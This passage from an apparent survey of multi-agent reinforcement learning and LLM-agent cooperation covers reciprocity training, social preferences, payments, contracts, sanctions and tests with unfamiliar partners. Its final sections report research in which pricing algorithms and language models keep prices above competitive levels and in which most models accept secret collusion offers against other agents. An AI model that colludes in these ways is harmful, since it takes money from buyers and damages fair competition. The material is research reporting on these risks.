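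Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the separate independent learners. Their agents use sequence models, networks that take the whole history of a game as input and can adapt to a partner within that game. Each agent was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and played half of its 100-round games against another learner and half against a partner with a random fixed strategy, without being told which it was facing. To do well, it had to work out its partner's strategy and respond to it, which made it open to extortion. As in the earlier work, mutual extortion then led to cooperation.

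On average over ten runs, the agents moved to defection if they knew who their partner was or if they trained only with another learner. The second result is harder to interpret, because those agents also went without some initial training on recorded games between random strategies. All these results come from the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent immediately knows what its partner did, unlike agents in a large group who see only the group's total use.

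### Training language models to reciprocate

Language models start out somewhat cooperative, but further training can remove this tendency. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families with ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent learning from its own reward. The models ended up playing greedily in all three games.

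In one game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. In each round, each agent privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands together determine which agent values each coin at 10 and which at 1. The agents exchange messages and then claim coins. If they claim more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its claim. Giving every coin to the agent that values it more yields an average of 50 per agent per round. If both agents claim everything, the average is 27.5. The greedily trained models told each other their hands truthfully and then both claimed all the coins.

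Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average. Leaving out discounting, the method replaces agent i's advantage Aᵢ with

Aᵢ + β · Aⱼ · (sum of i's earlier advantages)

where β is a positive weight. Suppose β is 0.25 and an action costs i 1 but benefits j by 3. If i's earlier advantages add up to 2, the result is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so training makes the action more likely. If they add up to −2, the result is −2.5, and training makes it less likely. The agent thus learns to help a partner when things have gone well and to stop when they have gone badly.

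The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs. The cooperators had trained on the sum of both agents' rewards:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
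| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gain from full cooperation in return for protection against greedy partners. They also exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent. Two of eight runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with Olmo, another model family, broke down. Training requires the other agent's advantage estimates, which a competing company would have little reason to share.

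Agents given ordinary training became greedy even when they also played against older versions of themselves. This fits what Weis and colleagues found, that practicing only with other learners isn't enough. Older copies of one agent may be too similar to each other to teach it to adapt. Future experiments could test whether a pool of random strategies works better for language models.

An agent can also use the same influence for its own benefit. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) studied pairs of language-model agents in which one, the "shaper", tries to steer what the other learns. It tested shaping both for the shaper's own advantage and in support of cooperation.

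### Giving agents social preferences

A designer can change agents' rewards instead of predicting how others learn. A price on a capped resource, or an unequal share of that price, changes an agent's reward only through the agent's own use of the resource. Social preferences make other agents' returns part of the reward.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a rule from behavioural economics:

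uᵢ = rᵢ − a · (average amount by which others are ahead) − g · (average amount by which i is ahead)

Here a is the weight on envy and g the weight on guilt. Suppose one agent in Cleanup collects 9 apples while its partner cleans and gets 1, but each would get 5 if they shared the work. With g = 0.6 and a = 0, the first agent values the unequal outcome at 9 − 0.6 × 8 = 4.2, so it would rather share the work and get 5. Envy affects only the agent that is behind, giving it a reason to stop cleaning or to punish its partner.

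Rewards in these games arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running averages of recent rewards. Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup, where it led agents to contribute. In Harvest, the game of regrowing apples, envy helped because envious agents punished those that took too much. Both motives require agents to see each other's rewards and measure them on a common scale.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for the other agent's return with a preference for equal returns. For two agents with positive returns, the rule is

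u = (w · Rₛᵣ + (1 − w) · Rₒᵣ)^(1/ρ), with Rₛᵣ = (own return)^ρ and Rₒᵣ = (other's return)^ρ

The weight w is on the agent's own return, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. They compared these agents with three others in Cleanup, with ten runs for each type. In the harder version, the cleaning beam failed half the time:

| Agents trained on | Both clean, harder version | Both clean, normal version | Total reward per step, harder version |
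|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Average reward of both agents | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

Averaging the rewards always led to one cleaner and one collector, probably because the average doesn't depend on who does the work. However, Wei and colleagues searched for good settings for their own method but report tuning only the learning rate for the others. Their agents also did best in Harvest, but that comparison used a single random seed.

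The chosen agents in Cleanup were extremely altruistic, with w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, so they gave their partner's return more than twice the weight of their own. If one of them gets 1 and its partner gets 9, it values the outcome at about 5.1, slightly more than the 5 it assigns when both get 5. It would therefore keep cleaning for a selfish stranger. Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tend not to punish free riders.

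A designer can also judge the group as a whole and have a program work out individual rewards. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) rank whole episodes of Harvest by a group measure such as sustainability, equality or peace. A network then learns to assign rewards to individual observations and actions so that better-ranked episodes get higher total rewards, and the agents train on these rewards. Changing the measure changes the agents' behaviour without anyone writing a new reward rule. Caftory and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because they tested it in only one game.

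*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) comes closer to testing scarcity. Two agents share a tree of 16 apples in an environment with disruptions. The researchers score each episode on how well consumption, the apple supply, equality and regular access to food hold up and recover. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score counts heavily. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 give 0.57, although their ordinary average is 0.81. Agents trained on a mix of their own rewards and rewards learned from these scores ran out of apples less often.

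The choice of group measure also determines who does the unpleasant work. When Gallego applied the program-writing method described earlier to ten agents in Cleanup, some versions aimed to maximize the total return and others the return of the worst-off agent. The AI agent that designed the procedure included an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a rotation of cleaning duty, only under the second aim. With Gemini as the model writing the programs, equality rose from 0.55 to 0.98, while the total fell by about 1%.

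### Payments, contracts and sanctions

Payments between agents can encourage cooperation without changing the agents' preferences. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, both are better off if the partner pays the agent between 1 and 3 to cooperate.

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents learn for themselves how to reward one another. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a second network that decides how much reward to give others for their actions. A recipient learns from its own reward plus any reward others give it. The giver works out how its rewards will change the recipient's next learning step, and how that change will affect its own return. It then adjusts the rewards to increase that return, minus a penalty for giving. This is the same idea as LOLA, except that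 the agent influences others through the rewards it gives.

In the two-agent Escape Room game, one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point of reward, so that the other can leave and earn 10. Independent learners failed to cooperate, while agents that could give each other rewards came close to the best possible total of 9. The method assumes that the giver can see what others do and model how they learn, and that the recipient counts what it is given as reward, so a program that ignores these rewards wouldn't respond. The game also has no shared supply that the agents could use up.

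Under a contract, agents agree on payments in advance. Suppose two agents agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 4 − 2 = 2 instead of 4, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, whatever the other agent does, and if both cooperate, neither has to pay.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, add a stage to the game in which agents can propose and accept binding contracts of this kind. They prove that if the agents can all observe the whole state and write detailed enough contracts, every equilibrium of a standard type reaches the highest possible total return. Their experiments with reinforcement learners included pollution control and a common resource that agents can overuse. But for the contracts to be binding, someone must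 be able to check what each agent did and transfer the reward.

Sanctions work without prior agreement, but somebody has to carry them out. In Wei and colleagues' version of Cleanup, a punished agent loses 50 and the punisher loses 1. An agent that gains 10 by leaving the cleaning to others would stop if it expected punishment more than 20% of the time. But the punisher bears the whole burden of enforcement, while everyone benefits from a cleaner river. In these experiments, agents often punished each other at first, when they acted almost at random, but quickly learned not to.

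*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that get extra reward for punishing in line with the group. Every agent sees all sanctions and trains a classifier to predict which behaviour the group disapproves of. Norms emerged, and the paper examines when they benefit the group. The agents don't need to know each other's rewards, but the sanctions have to be visible, as the monitoring in Ostrom's fisheries was. Because the extra reward is for agreeing with the group, agents can also end up enforcing a useless or harmful rule.

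### Cooperation with strangers

Agents that trained together may cooperate only because they have learned each other's habits. Two delivery robots that both learned to keep right will pass each other safely, but either may collide with an equally cooperative robot that learned to keep left. Someone who tests agents only with their training partners would miss this problem.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of games that test how well trained agents do with agents they have never met. Researchers train a population of agents in a game, then mix some of them with unfamiliar agents whose policies are fixed. The score is the average return of the agents from the trained population. The first version had more than 80 such tests, including some on sharing resources, and revealed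 weaknesses that the agents' training results had not shown.

In 2023, a contest built on these tests attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. In *Melting Pot Contest* (2024), Trivedi, Khan and colleagues report that several entries did better than the established methods, but that the evaluation itself needed improvement. Training can therefore make agents better with strangers, but a higher score doesn't always mean more cooperation, because the score includes only the trained agents' returns and an agent can raise its average return by exploiting a generous stranger.

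The experiments of Piche and colleagues show both problems. The cooperators in the table did almost perfectly with each other but very badly with greedy partners. The Advantage Alignment agents coped with greedy partners, and new learners trained against them couldn't exploit them and learned to cooperate instead. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model run with low reasoning effort, was easier to exploit. A learner trained against it sometimes claimed to deserve more coins because scissors beats rock, and the model accepted this.

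Piche and colleagues always paired agents from matching training runs, so the average of 41.6 for Advantage Alignment with itself doesn't show how well two separately trained agents would cooperate. Pairing agents across the eight runs would easily test this. Weis and colleagues included unfamiliar partners in training, but those partners used simple strategies based only on the previous round.

### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

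Two sellers competing on price face a dilemma much like the ones above. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. If they cooperate by keeping prices high, they harm buyers.

Suppose buyers purchase 10 − P units at a price of P, and each unit costs the sellers 2. The buyers' gain is the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay:

| Price | Units sold | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' gain | Sum |
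|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 |

At a price of 4, the sellers get 75% of the extra profit a monopoly could make. They gain 12 and the buyers lose 14.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning. Each seller chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices. The sellers couldn't communicate and weren't programmed to cooperate. In the main experiments with two sellers, they typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing sellers. The average was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

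The researchers then forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and over the next few rounds both gradually returned to high prices. This pattern is consistent with the sellers having learned to punish undercutting.

Other economists doubt that punishment is the main cause. A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged. If a low price did badly early on, when the rival was also charging little, the seller may stop trying it and never discover that undercutting would now be profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices were much closer to competitive levels when the learners also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*,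 attribute such results to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated strategies. High payoffs alone aren't evidence of punishment either, since idealised Q-learners, as noted earlier, can earn more than the equilibrium payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma without ever settling.

To test whether sellers keep prices high by mistake or because undercutting is punished, one can freeze one seller's policy and train a new learner thoroughly against it. If the new learner earns more by undercutting, the old high price was a mistake, whereas if the frozen seller's response makes undercutting unprofitable, the price was sustained by punishment. Both may occur, in different runs or with different algorithms. Buyers lose the same amount either way, but better exploration would lower prices that rest on a mistake and might not lower prices that rest on punishment.

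Language models can arrive at high prices without long trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices in a simulated market, and the models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how high the prices went. The risk of a price war often appeared in the models' written reasoning, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation played a part, although such text may not reflect what determined the price.

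Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, cite studies in which language models divided markets among themselves or coordinated as sellers in auctions. In their experiments, most models accepted an offer to cooperate secretly with one agent against the others, even when the offer described this as unfair. The two models that refused this offer accepted a neutrally worded one. In Cleanup and a card game, such alliances made rewards less equal.

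The methods that help agents escape a dilemma can also help them collude, because they consider only the returns of the agents involved. LOLA or Advantage Alignment could teach two sellers to answer a high price with a high price. Binding contracts would let the sellers maximize their combined return, which in the example above means charging the monopoly price of 6. If the total also included the buyers' gain, the best price would be 2. Social preferences also leave out the buyers' interests when they cover only the other sellers.

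Holding back supply doesn't always hurt buyers, however. In the fish war described earlier, if the four rivals agreed to fish as a sole owner would, buyers would get fewer fish at first but almost twice as many once the stock had recovered. Buyers get no such benefit when sellers agree to sell less of a product that doesn't need time to regrow.
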